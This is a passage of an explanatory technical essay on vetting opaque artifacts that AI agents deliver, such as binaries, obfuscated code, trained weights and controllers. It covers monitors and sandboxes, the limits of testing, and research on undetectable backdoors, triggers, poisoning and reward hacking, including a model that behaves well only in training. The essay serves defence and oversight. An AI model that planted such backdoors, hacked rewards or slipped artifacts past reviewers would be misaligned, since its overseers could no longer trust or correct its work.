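# Opaque artifacts as AI actions: compiled binaries, trained weights and learned controllers

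## What makes an artifact opaque, and three ways to vet it

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out long tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and reporting back to the person who set the task. Much of what they produce is text that a person can check, but some of it is a finished object that keeps working after the agent has stopped, such as a compiled program, a newly trained model or the control software of a robot. An *artifact* is any finished object that an AI system delivers for use, as distinct from the messages and commands it issues while working. An *opaque artifact* is one whose behaviour a reviewer cannot work out by reading it in the time available before deployment. Opacity therefore depends on the reader and the deadline as well as the file, so a program that a specialist could work through in three weeks is opaque to a team that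 must deploy it within days.

A company that runs a language model on its own servers might ask an agent to make the service faster. The agent could rewrite a slow *GPU kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor and does one numerical step, such as a matrix multiplication, and deliver the source code. It could instead deliver the same work as a compiled library, or train a small model to answer routine requests so that the large one runs less often. All three could cut the response time by the same amount on the company's benchmark, but the source code is the only one the company can usefully read before it goes live.

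### What reviewers see of an agent's work

Most review of agents works step by step. A *monitor* is a person or program that inspects an AI system's output and can block it before it takes effect. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the monitor was at first the user, who approved each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing the user with a second model, which judges each risky action before it runs, based on the user's messages and the agent's own commands. File edits inside the project skip this check because people can review them later through version control. OpenAI's monitor reviews its agents' sessions after the fact, and it covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

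Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how well people catch dangerous commands, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command in plain text. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in somebody else's project, which probably made them less careful than an owner would be.

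With an opaque artifact, the reviewer loses even that chance. The reviewer is asked to approve an ordinary step, such as "compile this project" or "copy this file to the server". The consequences come later, when the library handles customers' requests with the server's permissions and no agent session is open for anyone to watch. According to its manual, Git, the most widely used version-control program, reports a change to a binary file only as "Binary files differ", unless someone has set up a converter that turns the file into text. If the agent wrote the source code in the same session, a reviewer can find it in the transcript, but must then confirm that the delivered file was built from that source alone.

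### Compiled binaries

The *source form* of an artifact is the human-readable description from which a known process produces it. For ordinary software, the source form is text in a language such as C or Rust, and the process is compilation. A compiled binary contains instructions for one family of processors and the data the program needs. Compilation removes most of the explanatory information in the source because the processor doesn't need it. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, report the loss of variable and function names, comments, and much of the information about data types. Compilation also turns loops and conditionals into jumps between addresses, and the compiler's optimisations rearrange what remains. Publishers then commonly "strip" the file. According to *SK2Decompile* (2025), stripping removes the symbol table, which holds the names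 and addresses of functions, and the debugging information that links instructions to source lines.

Getting back from the file to something legible takes two steps. Disassembly rewrites each machine instruction as a short mnemonic, which is close to a table lookup. Decompilation then tries to rebuild C-like text, called pseudo-C, from the assembly. An example comes from Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, who altered open-source network programs to see whether AI agents could find the changes. Here are seven instructions from one such binary, with the raw bytes on the left and the assembly on the right:

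```
b9 01 00 00 00     mov   ecx, 0x1
48 89 df           mov   rdi, rbx
ba e0 00 00 00     mov   edx, 0xe0
e8 b6 c6 ff ff     call  30550
49 89 c5           mov   r13, rax
48 85 c0           test  rax, rax
74 6e              je    33f10
```

The program loads some values into registers (one of them is hexadecimal e0, which is 224), calls the function at address 30550, keeps the result, and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, gives this for the same instructions:

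```
lVar18 = FUN_00130550(pcVar41, param_4, 0xe0, 1);
if (lVar18 != 0) {
```

Now the structure is visible: one call with four arguments, then a test of the result. The purpose is still missing, because Ghidra had to name the function after its address and the variables after their types and a running number. In the C source that Grabowski and colleagues print for a change of this kind, the corresponding line is

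```
if (opt = option_find(mess, sz, 224, 1)) {
```

and a programmer sees at once that the code is searching a message for option number 224. The binaries in their test often had hundreds or thousands of functions, and the altered part was a dozen lines or so.

Language models can supply plausible names and cleaner structure, which makes the output much easier to read but less trustworthy. *SoK*, a review of AI-based source recovery by Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports that classical decompilers preserve the low-level behaviour but produce ugly text, while language models may write flawless-looking code that behaves slightly differently from the binary. Few studies test for this difference. Of the 116 machine-learning studies whose evidence Shimane and colleagues examined, 89 compared the output with a reference, and far fewer ran the recovered code to see what it did. A reviewer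 can therefore use a fluent reconstruction to decide where to look in the binary, but approving the reconstruction would mean approving a different program.

A GPU kernel can be readable or opaque, depending on its form. An engineer who knows the field can read the source code, written in CUDA (Nvidia's extension of C++) or Triton (a language embedded in Python), though perhaps slowly. Once compiled for the chip, the kernel is a binary, and the tools for reading it are poor. Of the 18 AI-based recovery methods that Kohli and colleagues tabulate, only PtxDec handles GPU code. It works from PTX, the assembly-like intermediate language that Nvidia's compilers emit before the final machine instructions.

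A compiled binary normally has readable source code, but the recipient may not get it. If AI systems wrote machine code directly, as Elon Musk has predicted in a claim that the blogger es617 discusses, no source would exist.

### Obfuscated code

Obfuscated code is still text in a programming language, but someone has rewritten it, usually with a tool, to make it hard to read without changing what it does. The names are meaningless, the text strings are encoded, and the control flow is needlessly indirect. Everything the program does is still in the file, but the rewriting removes the clues that programmers leave to help others read their code. In that respect, the result resembles decompiled pseudo-C.

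Code can become opaque without anyone meaning to hide anything. Web developers "minify" JavaScript to make pages load faster, which strips out layout and shortens names. Xygeni's *No Binary Artifacts*, a security vendor's account of a rule against keeping executables in source repositories, lists minified JavaScript alongside machine code compiled from C. The Git manual similarly recognizes that some files made of ordinary characters are "opaque to a human reader", and gives PostScript, a page-description language, as its example. A text file therefore may not qualify as source form. The test is whether a person would maintain the program in that form, and developers nearly always keep a cleaner version of minified or obfuscated code elsewhere. An AI system that wrote the obfuscated text directly might have no cleaner version.

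### Trained weights

*Weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine what a neural network does. A weights file consists mostly of long arrays of these numbers, each labeled with the layer it belongs to. A small language model with a billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes. The program that loads the file and does the multiplications is short and readable, but it is much the same for a model that gives sound medical advice and one that gives dangerous advice, because the difference between them is all in the weights.

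*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. The agent in the server example would probably make its small model this way. Comparing the file before and after would show that a great many numbers had each changed slightly, but not which behaviours had changed as a result.

Nobody has written a readable source that specifies what trained weights do, as a C program specifies what its binary does, so no publisher can be asked to release one. A language model is produced from a starting model, a training script and training examples. The script and examples are readable text, but neither is stored in the weights file, and they describe how the model was trained rather than how it behaves afterwards. Someone who has read every training example still has to run the model to find out how it answers a question that is not among them.

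### Learned controllers

A *learned controller* is a trained network that maps sensor readings to commands for a machine. For example, it might take in joint angles and speeds and output motor torques many times a second. It too is a file of weights, often a tiny one. A network with 20 readings, two hidden layers of 64 units and 8 commands has about 6,000 numbers.

Size is not what makes it hard to read. Control engineers have long used rules such as

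$$u = -Kx,$$

where $x$ is the list of readings, measured as deviations from where they should be, $u$ is the list of commands, and $K$ is a table of gains. Each entry of $K$ has a meaning that an engineer can state, for instance how hard the second motor pushes back per degree of tilt. Even the smallest useful network has a different form:

$$u = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The entries of $W_1$ feed into unnamed intermediate quantities. The $\max$ switches some of these off and others on as the readings change, so the effect of a given number depends on the machine's situation.

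Developers commonly train such networks by trial and error in a simulator, using a formula that awards points for good behaviour. The simulator and the formula are readable, but neither is in the file. Even with the formula, a reviewer would know only what the developers rewarded, and the network may have learned to earn points in ways they did not intend. A controller also acts in a loop, where each command moves the machine and changes the next reading. Checking individual responses therefore does not show where a long sequence of them will lead.

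### Unreadable, and too expensive to read

The word "opaque" covers two conditions. A compiled or obfuscated program can be read, but hardly anyone does the work required. Its behaviour follows from explicit instructions, so more analysts with more time would understand more of it. When Grabowski and colleagues tried a 50-megabyte web server written in Go, Ghidra took 40 minutes to load the file and then returned incorrect data, while a commercial tool had usable code ready in five minutes. Large networks are unreadable in a stronger sense, because nobody wrote down their behaviour and no current method can turn their numbers into a full account of it, however much effort is spent. Researchers do find meaningful parts inside networks, so "unreadable in principle" describes current knowledge and might not always hold.

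The distinction matters because the two conditions have different remedies. AI tools are making binaries easier to read, although the best model in the February 2026 test found only 49% of the planted changes, and the *false positive rate* (the share of clean artifacts wrongly flagged) was 28%. A company could also ask for a binary's source code, which it can't do for weights.

People who don't read a compiler's output can still read its input, and many thousands of users run the same compiler and would notice if it misbehaved. An agent's library may have been made once, for one customer, with no input available to read. These differences answer the objection that nobody reads compiler output better than es617's reply does. es617 says that compilers are deterministic, whereas a language model may not give the same output for the same input. But timestamps, file paths and language settings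 can all make two builds of one source differ, according to a list kept by the project behind Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*.

### Sandboxed testing

A company that cannot read an artifact can still run it and watch what it does. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which people run an artifact to observe its behaviour and contain its damage. It can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at the other. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, describes containment, in which the sandbox and other outer boundaries determine what an action can reach once it runs. Containment fails if the artifact reaches something outside, and observation fails if the artifact behaves well throughout the test and badly afterwards. The two jobs can also conflict. Removing a sandbox's network connection helps contain the agent's library, but it also prevents people from seeing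 what the library would do with a connection.

A clean test result is evidence only if the test included the conditions that matter. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, and the *trigger* is the input or circumstance that switches it on. A test that doesn't include the trigger will miss the backdoor. Tests can miss unintentional bugs in the same way, such as a kernel that gives wrong results only for one unusual matrix size.

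To know what counts as bad, the tester also needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what an artifact must and must not do, against which people can test it or prove it correct. "Faster, with the same answers on these 500 prompts" is a poor specification, because a small model that had memorised the 500 answers would pass. That would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a test in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. Some engineers continue monitoring the artifact in service with a *runtime guard*, a simple, trusted component that monitors an untrusted one and overrides it when a limit is near. This works where the limit is easy to measure, like the temperature of a motor, but it is much harder to measure whether a language model's answer is wrong.

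### Provenance

*Provenance* is a checkable record of who or what made an artifact, from which inputs and by which steps. The industry specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out how to produce and check such records. The machine that builds the software signs a statement of the source it used, and the recipient verifies the signature. If reviewers have read that source, their review also applies to the binary.

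It carries over only as far as the recipient can trust the build machine, and SLSA acknowledges that some platform must always be trusted. A *reproducible build*, in which the same source and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical binary, reduces the need for that trust because anyone can repeat the build and compare the results. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* notes that with several independent rebuilders, a result that differs from the others is suspect.

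SLSA also doesn't cover whether the code is good or whether the producer intended to make malicious software. Those exclusions are reasonable for software from an established vendor, but in the server example they leave out most of what the company wants to know, because the producer is the agent whose work is in doubt. A signed record that the library came from the agent's source is useful once somebody has read that source. For the small model, the record would list a starting model, a dataset and a training script, but even a fully accurate record could leave the model's behaviour unknown.

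### Source form only

The strictest approach is to require the agent to deliver only source code, which the company then builds with its own tools. The company doesn't need to establish where the binary came from, because it made the binary itself. For the kernel, this adds almost no work, because Triton compiles kernel source when the program runs.

The rule assumes a faithful compiler and text in a form a person would maintain, which rules out obfuscated code. Most importantly, it assumes that someone reads the text. The 13.6% figure is discouraging about this last assumption, although other data from Anthropic suggest that people look harder at larger and rarer decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of single permission prompts. Reviewing code is perhaps closer to reviewing a plan than to answering a prompt.

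The rule would either have to change its meaning for the small model or forbid the model outright. The company could require the training script and data and do the fine-tuning itself. It would then know the model's origin, but nobody would have worked out its behaviour by reading it, so the company would have to go back to testing.

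## What can be proved about testing and searching an unread artifact

Mathematicians have proved some guarantees and more limits on what can be learned by testing an unread artifact or searching its file for hidden behaviour. Each theorem makes assumptions about the artifact, its tester and its maker, and it applies to an agent's library or small model only if those assumptions hold.

### No procedure is right about every program

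Henry Gordon Rice proved the broadest limit in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as computing the right total for every invoice. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether the program has that property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which a simple tool can check.

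An argument about computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs, shows why. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a detector D classifies every program correctly. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P itself and infects other programs only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "not a virus", P infects other programs, and if D returns "virus", P does nothing. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include the detection of trigger-based behaviour in a review of undecidable problems in malware analysis, so the limit also applies to backdoors.

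A vendor who advertises a scanner with no misses and no false alarms on arbitrary programs is therefore mistaken. But a company vetting one library needs much less. That library may be provably safe, even though no method works for all libraries. The contradiction in Cohen's argument also disappears if D may answer "unknown". A cautious company can block whatever its tool cannot clear, though this will also block some harmless programs. It can also accept only artifacts in a restricted format that a machine can check.

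Weights already come in a restricted format. The small controller described earlier performs a fixed number of multiplications and stops, and its 20 readings can take only finitely many values. In principle a tester could try every combination, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. But if each reading is a 16-bit number, there are $2^{320}$ combinations, or about $10^{96}$. A backdoor in a network can stay hidden because searching for it takes too much computation, and the theorems about networks are mostly about how much computation is needed.

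### What a clean test record establishes

Testers who cannot try everything can try a sample. Suppose an artifact fails with probability $p$ each time it runs, and a tester runs it $n$ times on independent inputs drawn in the same way as the inputs it will meet in use. The probability that all $n$ runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. To get a bound at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

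$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than this, fewer than one in twenty test campaigns would finish without a failure. A company that wants to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 runs with no failures. It can do this for the agent's library by replaying 30,000 logged requests through the old and new versions and comparing the answers. If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. Fixing the fault doesn't restore the old bound, because the repaired library is a new artifact with no test record.

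Testing requires an impractical number of runs when the required failure rate is very low. In the early 1990s, engineers expected flight-critical components of commercial aircraft to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes three billion missions without a failure. That is 30 billion hours, or about 3.4 million years on one machine and 3,400 years on a thousand machines. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method they knew of could avoid this problem, including reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of faults testers have found and fixed.

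Butler and Finelli also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version failed independently once in a thousand runs, three would fail together once in a billion. They objected that nobody can confirm this independence by experiment at such low failure rates. The objection applies at least as strongly to a company that asks three agents for the same kernel, particularly if all three run on the same language model and have learned the same mistakes.

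Later writers on software reliability have mostly agreed. Littlewood says in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which may be good enough for a service that answers customers' routine questions but would be far too high for a system that makes a safety decision many times a second.

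### Triggers that the tests leave out

The $3/n$ bound covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs, so it doesn't apply when someone who knows a trigger sends it deliberately.

Suppose the agent's library misbehaves when a request contains one particular 64-bit value. There are $2^{64}$ such values, about $1.8\times10^{19}$. A tester who tries a billion random values a second for a year makes about $3.2\times10^{16}$ attempts, so the chance of hitting the right one is

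$$\frac{3.2\times10^{16}}{1.8\times10^{19}} \approx 0.17\%.$$

After that year, the tester could truthfully report a failure rate below one in ten thousand trillion on random inputs, but the library would still fail every time someone sent the trigger value. Shorter triggers are much easier to find. At the same speed, random testing would probably find a 32-bit value within seconds.

A trigger for a language model can be an ordinary-looking phrase. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a small model agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. The model reads the phrase as four tokens, or word pieces, from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about $5.8\times10^{18}$ possible four-token sequences, roughly a third of the number of 64-bit values, and no one can run a language model a billion times a second. Finding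 a trigger is probably somewhat easier than trying every sequence, since training on one phrase may well make similar phrases work too.

Testers can do better than picking inputs at random because they have the file. An analyst can disassemble a program and find an instruction that compares the input with a fixed 64-bit value. Whether an analyst can find a backdoor in weights in a similar way depends on how the backdoor got there.

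### Backdoors that nobody can find in the weights

The classic case for networks is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the firm can plant some backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the full weights and the training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

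The proof assumes that the attacker builds the weights. The firm runs the training, controls its random numbers, and delivers the finished file. The strongest form of the result covers only two kinds of shallow network, both far simpler than a language model. Khilar cites later theorems by Choudhary and colleagues, who extended the result to pretrained image networks, and by Bogdanov and colleagues, who found a class of deep networks where even an auditor with unlimited computing time would fail. Both theorems also assume that the attacker builds the weights. Khilar adds that finding a trigger is at least as hard as detecting a backdoor, because anyone with a candidate trigger can confirm it by running the model.

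An agent that trains the small model and hands over the weights is in the same position as the bank's outside firm. The company can't rule out such a backdoor by inspection, at least for the kinds of networks the proofs cover. An agent would have to plant one on purpose, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it would.

As an alternative, Goldwasser and colleagues considered having the bank supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure. This could work when the firm contributes only computing power. It is much harder to arrange when the firm also contributes the expertise, as an agent usually would, and they left that case open. The bank could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt any hidden backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors survive this.

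### The defender's game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) considered a defender with an easier job. The defender sees one input at the moment of use and has to say whether that input triggers a backdoor, rather than judging the model in advance. The functions in this game output 0 or 1 and all come from an agreed class $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

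1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an honest function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has the complete description of the function and must say which case it is.

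Guessing wins half the time. The class counts as defendable if some strategy wins almost always, even against an attacker who knows the strategy.

Drawing the trigger at random restricts the attacker, and without this restriction the defender would have no hope of winning. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could begin with a function that has one odd exception, then "insert a backdoor" by moving the exception to another input. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

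How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or *VC dimension*, which is the largest number $d$ such that functions in the class can label some set of $d$ inputs in all $2^d$ possible ways. For example, alarm rules of the form "answer 1 if the temperature is at least $t$" have a VC dimension of 1. A single temperature can get either label, depending on $t$, but no choice of $t$ labels the lower of two temperatures 1 and the higher one 0. Rules that answer 1 only inside an interval have a VC dimension of 2.

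With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor. When $\varepsilon$ is as large as $1/d$, the attacker can spread the inputs evenly over $d$ points that the class can label in every way, and then flip one label. Every labelling of those points is as legitimate as every other, so the flip leaves no trace.

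When $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, the defender can use learning. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. A sample that small probably contains no altered inputs, so the prediction reflects the honest function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the suspect function's answer differs from the vote.

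Rarity therefore helps this defender, although it makes random testing impractical. A tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of triggering a backdoor that affects one input in a billion. In a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the same backdoor gives $d\varepsilon$ of one in a million, and the defender almost never loses. The guarantee is much less useful for language models, because a network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. If a model's VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors far rarer than one input in a billion, and the defender would need enormous samples to use it.

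The voting strategy also takes exponential time in general, so Christiano and colleagues then studied defenders who must work in polynomial time. They proved that a class is efficiently defendable if it is efficiently *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct"). For such a class, an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation of that function. They also showed that the converse is false by constructing a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

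The class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, under standard cryptographic assumptions about one-way functions and obfuscation. Against a suitable attacker, an efficient defender can do barely better than a coin flip, even when given the trigger. Circuits can express any program with a reasonable limit on its running time, so the result applies to compiled and obfuscated programs as well as to networks.

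Decision trees, by contrast, allow a defence that needs fewer resources than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, with each answer determining the next question, until it reaches a *leaf* that holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth $k$ receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in the honest tree and one at depth $k^*$ in the backdoored tree. Every input that gives the same answers as the trigger along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all such inputs. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf in at least one of the trees.

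For example, suppose each tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most $2^{-60}$ of inputs. For an input that triggers the backdoor, the depths $k$ and $k^*$ of the leaves it reaches in the two trees add up to at least 60, so one of them is at least 30. A random input reaches depth 30 or more in the honest tree with probability at most $1000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can run the tree once on each input and reject any that reaches depth 30 or more.

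This defence works because an exception for one rare input must be visible in how the tree reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and want them for richer classes, but nobody knows what could replace tree depth in a large network. They give a small Boolean formula with a planted exception in which every gate receives ordinary inputs. Checking each gate separately would miss the exception, though rewriting the formula first might expose it.

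They also acknowledge that the game differs from the case that worries them, a model that behaves well while it recognises its training and badly afterwards. Nothing would make such a model's trigger random. The defence by learning is also awkward in that case, because it would rely on the same kind of process that produced the bad behaviour. But the developer would have a record of the whole training run, which the defender in the game does not get.

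### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares a defence that never tries to detect anything to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. The defence relies on tasks that are *random self-reducible*. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) informally defines a function as having this property if one can efficiently work out its value at any input from its values at random inputs.

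The simplest case is a linear function $L$ in arithmetic modulo $N$, where numbers wrap around after $N-1$ as hours do on a clock. Linear means that $L(a+b)=L(a)+L(b)$. Suppose a suspect program $f$ agrees with $L$ on all but a fraction $e$ of inputs, and an attacker chose which inputs to spoil. A user who wants the value at $x$ doesn't ask for $f(x)$. The user draws a random $r$ and computes

$$f(x+r) - f(r).$$

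If both values are right, the result is $L(x+r)-L(r)=L(x)$. The inputs $r$ and $x+r$ are each uniformly random, whatever $x$ is. Each of the two calls therefore has probability $e$ of landing on a spoiled input, and the probability that at least one does is at most $2e$. This bound holds for every $x$, including the triggers.

For instance, let $L(x)=7x$ modulo 100, and let $f$ be right everywhere except at 13, where it returns 0 instead of 91. A user who wants the value at 13 and draws $r=58$ computes $f(71)=97$ and $f(58)=6$, and subtracts to get 91. Only two of the hundred possible draws, $r=0$ and $r=13$, give a wrong answer, because they make one of the calls $f(13)$. The error rate at 13 therefore falls from 100% to 2%. Taking the majority answer from 11 runs with fresh random numbers reduces it to about three in a hundred million.

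The correction removes the weakness of random testing described above. If a tester who knows the right answers sees no errors in 30,000 runs on uniformly random inputs, then $e$ is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This bound is an average over inputs, so an attacker can get around it by choosing inputs on which the uncorrected artifact fails. If the bound holds, the correction limits the chance of a wrong answer to at most 2 in 10,000 on every input.

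The catch is that few tasks have the right structure. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* credits Lipton with a self-corrector for every function that one can write as a low-degree polynomial, including the permanent, a number computed from a square matrix. Matrix multiplication qualifies too, which is interesting for GPU kernels. With random matrices $R$ and $S$,

$$AB = (A+R)(B+S) - (A+R)S - R(B+S) + RS,$$

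and in modular arithmetic each of the four products on the right has uniformly random factors. A company could use the agent's kernel for all four and be wrong with probability at most $4e$ on any pair of matrices. It would also have made the kernel four times slower, which defeats the purpose unless the kernel was more than four times as fast as the old one.

Most kernels work with approximations to real numbers inside a limited range. The simple trick fails there because adding a random number to $x$ no longer gives a uniformly random input and may give one outside the range. Goldwasser and colleagues solved this for functions close to linear. Their procedure draws two random points on a straight line with $x$, each uniformly distributed by itself, and uses the line through the two answers to estimate the value at $x$. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

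The procedure loses precision because small errors at the two points grow by a factor of about $n$, the number of input variables. But it needs no new training data, and the number of calls to the suspect model doesn't depend on $n$. When the noise in the true data is harmless, errors grow more slowly in a refined version of the procedure.

For polynomials of degree $\deg$, the same idea needs $\deg+1$ points on the line, and the error can grow by a factor of order $(n\deg^2)^{\deg}$. With 20 variables and degree 3, that expression is about 5.8 million. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to extract a complete clean model when the true answers depend mainly on a limited number of simple patterns in a string of bits. They call such functions Fourier-heavy, and shallow decision trees are one example.

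All these guarantees depend on the structure of the model's task. The model itself only needs good average accuracy, which the user can measure. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could protect practical models. The task of answering customers' requests has no known structure of this kind, because nobody can work out the right reply to one customer from the replies to random others.

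Rewording the customer's message a few times and comparing the answers is much weaker, though it may look similar. The reworded messages all stay close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt the answers to every input near a given one without noticeably lowering average accuracy.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

The impossibility proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who controls only some of the training examples cannot get the same protection from cryptography.

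A backdoor contains a rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Suppose the rule enters training only through labels, so that the attacker supplies $m$ inputs, each marked as trigger or non-trigger by the response paired with it. If training then yields a model that misbehaves on new triggers and behaves well on other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from $m$ labelled examples. Anyone else with $m$ such examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Therefore, nobody can use this method to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. This holds even if the rule has a secret key, because the key also reaches the weights only through the labels.

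Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one hidden position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy. A defender with the same number of labelled examples reached 85–93%.

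A hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024. The attacker and defender both scored within two percentage points of chance on new lists. The attacker's models classified the lists they had trained on with 82–87% accuracy, but they had memorised those examples without learning the rule. Results for three published backdoor methods for text were like those for the easy rule, with the attacker and defender never more than two points apart.

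The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes the defender already has labelled triggers, and a company with thousands of those would know it had a backdoor. Kaneko says that the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists, and that an attacker can make representative triggers hard to obtain.

In one experiment, an existing search method generated the labels from the suspect model. This worked well enough when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten. The search also had an easier task than real auditors often face, because it was given the exact sentence that the backdoor would produce. How well scanners work without such help has to be tested by experiment.

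The definition of poisoning is also strict. The training inputs must come from the distribution on which the backdoor will operate, and the attacker may not tamper with the random numbers, edit the weights directly, or use an outside service when the model runs. An agent that fine-tunes a model and delivers the weights file can do all of these things, so the company cannot rely on Kaneko's theorem.

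If the agent delivers only training data, and the company runs its own training script with its own random numbers, the agent can no longer use most of those routes. It could still choose unusual training inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover. Taking the data instead of the weights removes the freedom that the known undetectable backdoors depend on, but the company still has to find its first trigger.

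## Machine-checked proofs about a single binary or network

A proof that a particular artifact meets its specification would cover every input, so there would be no need to search for triggers. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs for individual programs. Finding a proof is usually hard, but a short program can easily check one by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. The producer of an artifact can therefore find the proof, and a recipient can check it without trusting the producer.

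### Code that arrives with a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula worked out this division of labour for machine code. He wanted an operating system to accept a binary from a stranger and run it at full speed, with no checks during execution. The procedure has four steps.

1. The recipient publishes a *safety policy*. It sets a condition for each operation that foreign code may perform, and it fixes what will be true when the code starts and what must be true when it returns.
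2. The producer compiles the program and runs a fixed procedure over the machine instructions. The result is a *verification condition*, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy. For each loop, the producer also has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program returns to the start of the loop.
3. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the binary.
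4. The recipient computes the formula again from the binary that arrived, and runs a checker over the attached proof. If every step is valid, the recipient loads the code.

Necula's main example adds up a list of integers. A shorter function of the same kind adds two:

```
LD   r1, 0(r0)     load the first number
LD   r2, 8(r0)     load the second number
ADD  r1, r2, r0    put the sum in r0
RET                return
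```

Suppose the policy guarantees that r0 initially holds the address of a pair of integers, eight bytes each. It requires r0 to hold an integer at the end, and it allows loads only from readable addresses. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. For r0 to be an integer at the end, r1 + r2 must be an integer before the addition, and each load adds the demand that its address be readable. Writing $m[a]$ for the contents of memory at address $a$, the formula is

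$$r_0 : \text{pair} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{readable}(r_0) \,\wedge\, \text{readable}(r_0+8) \,\wedge\, \big(m[r_0]+m[r_0+8]\big) : \text{int}.$$

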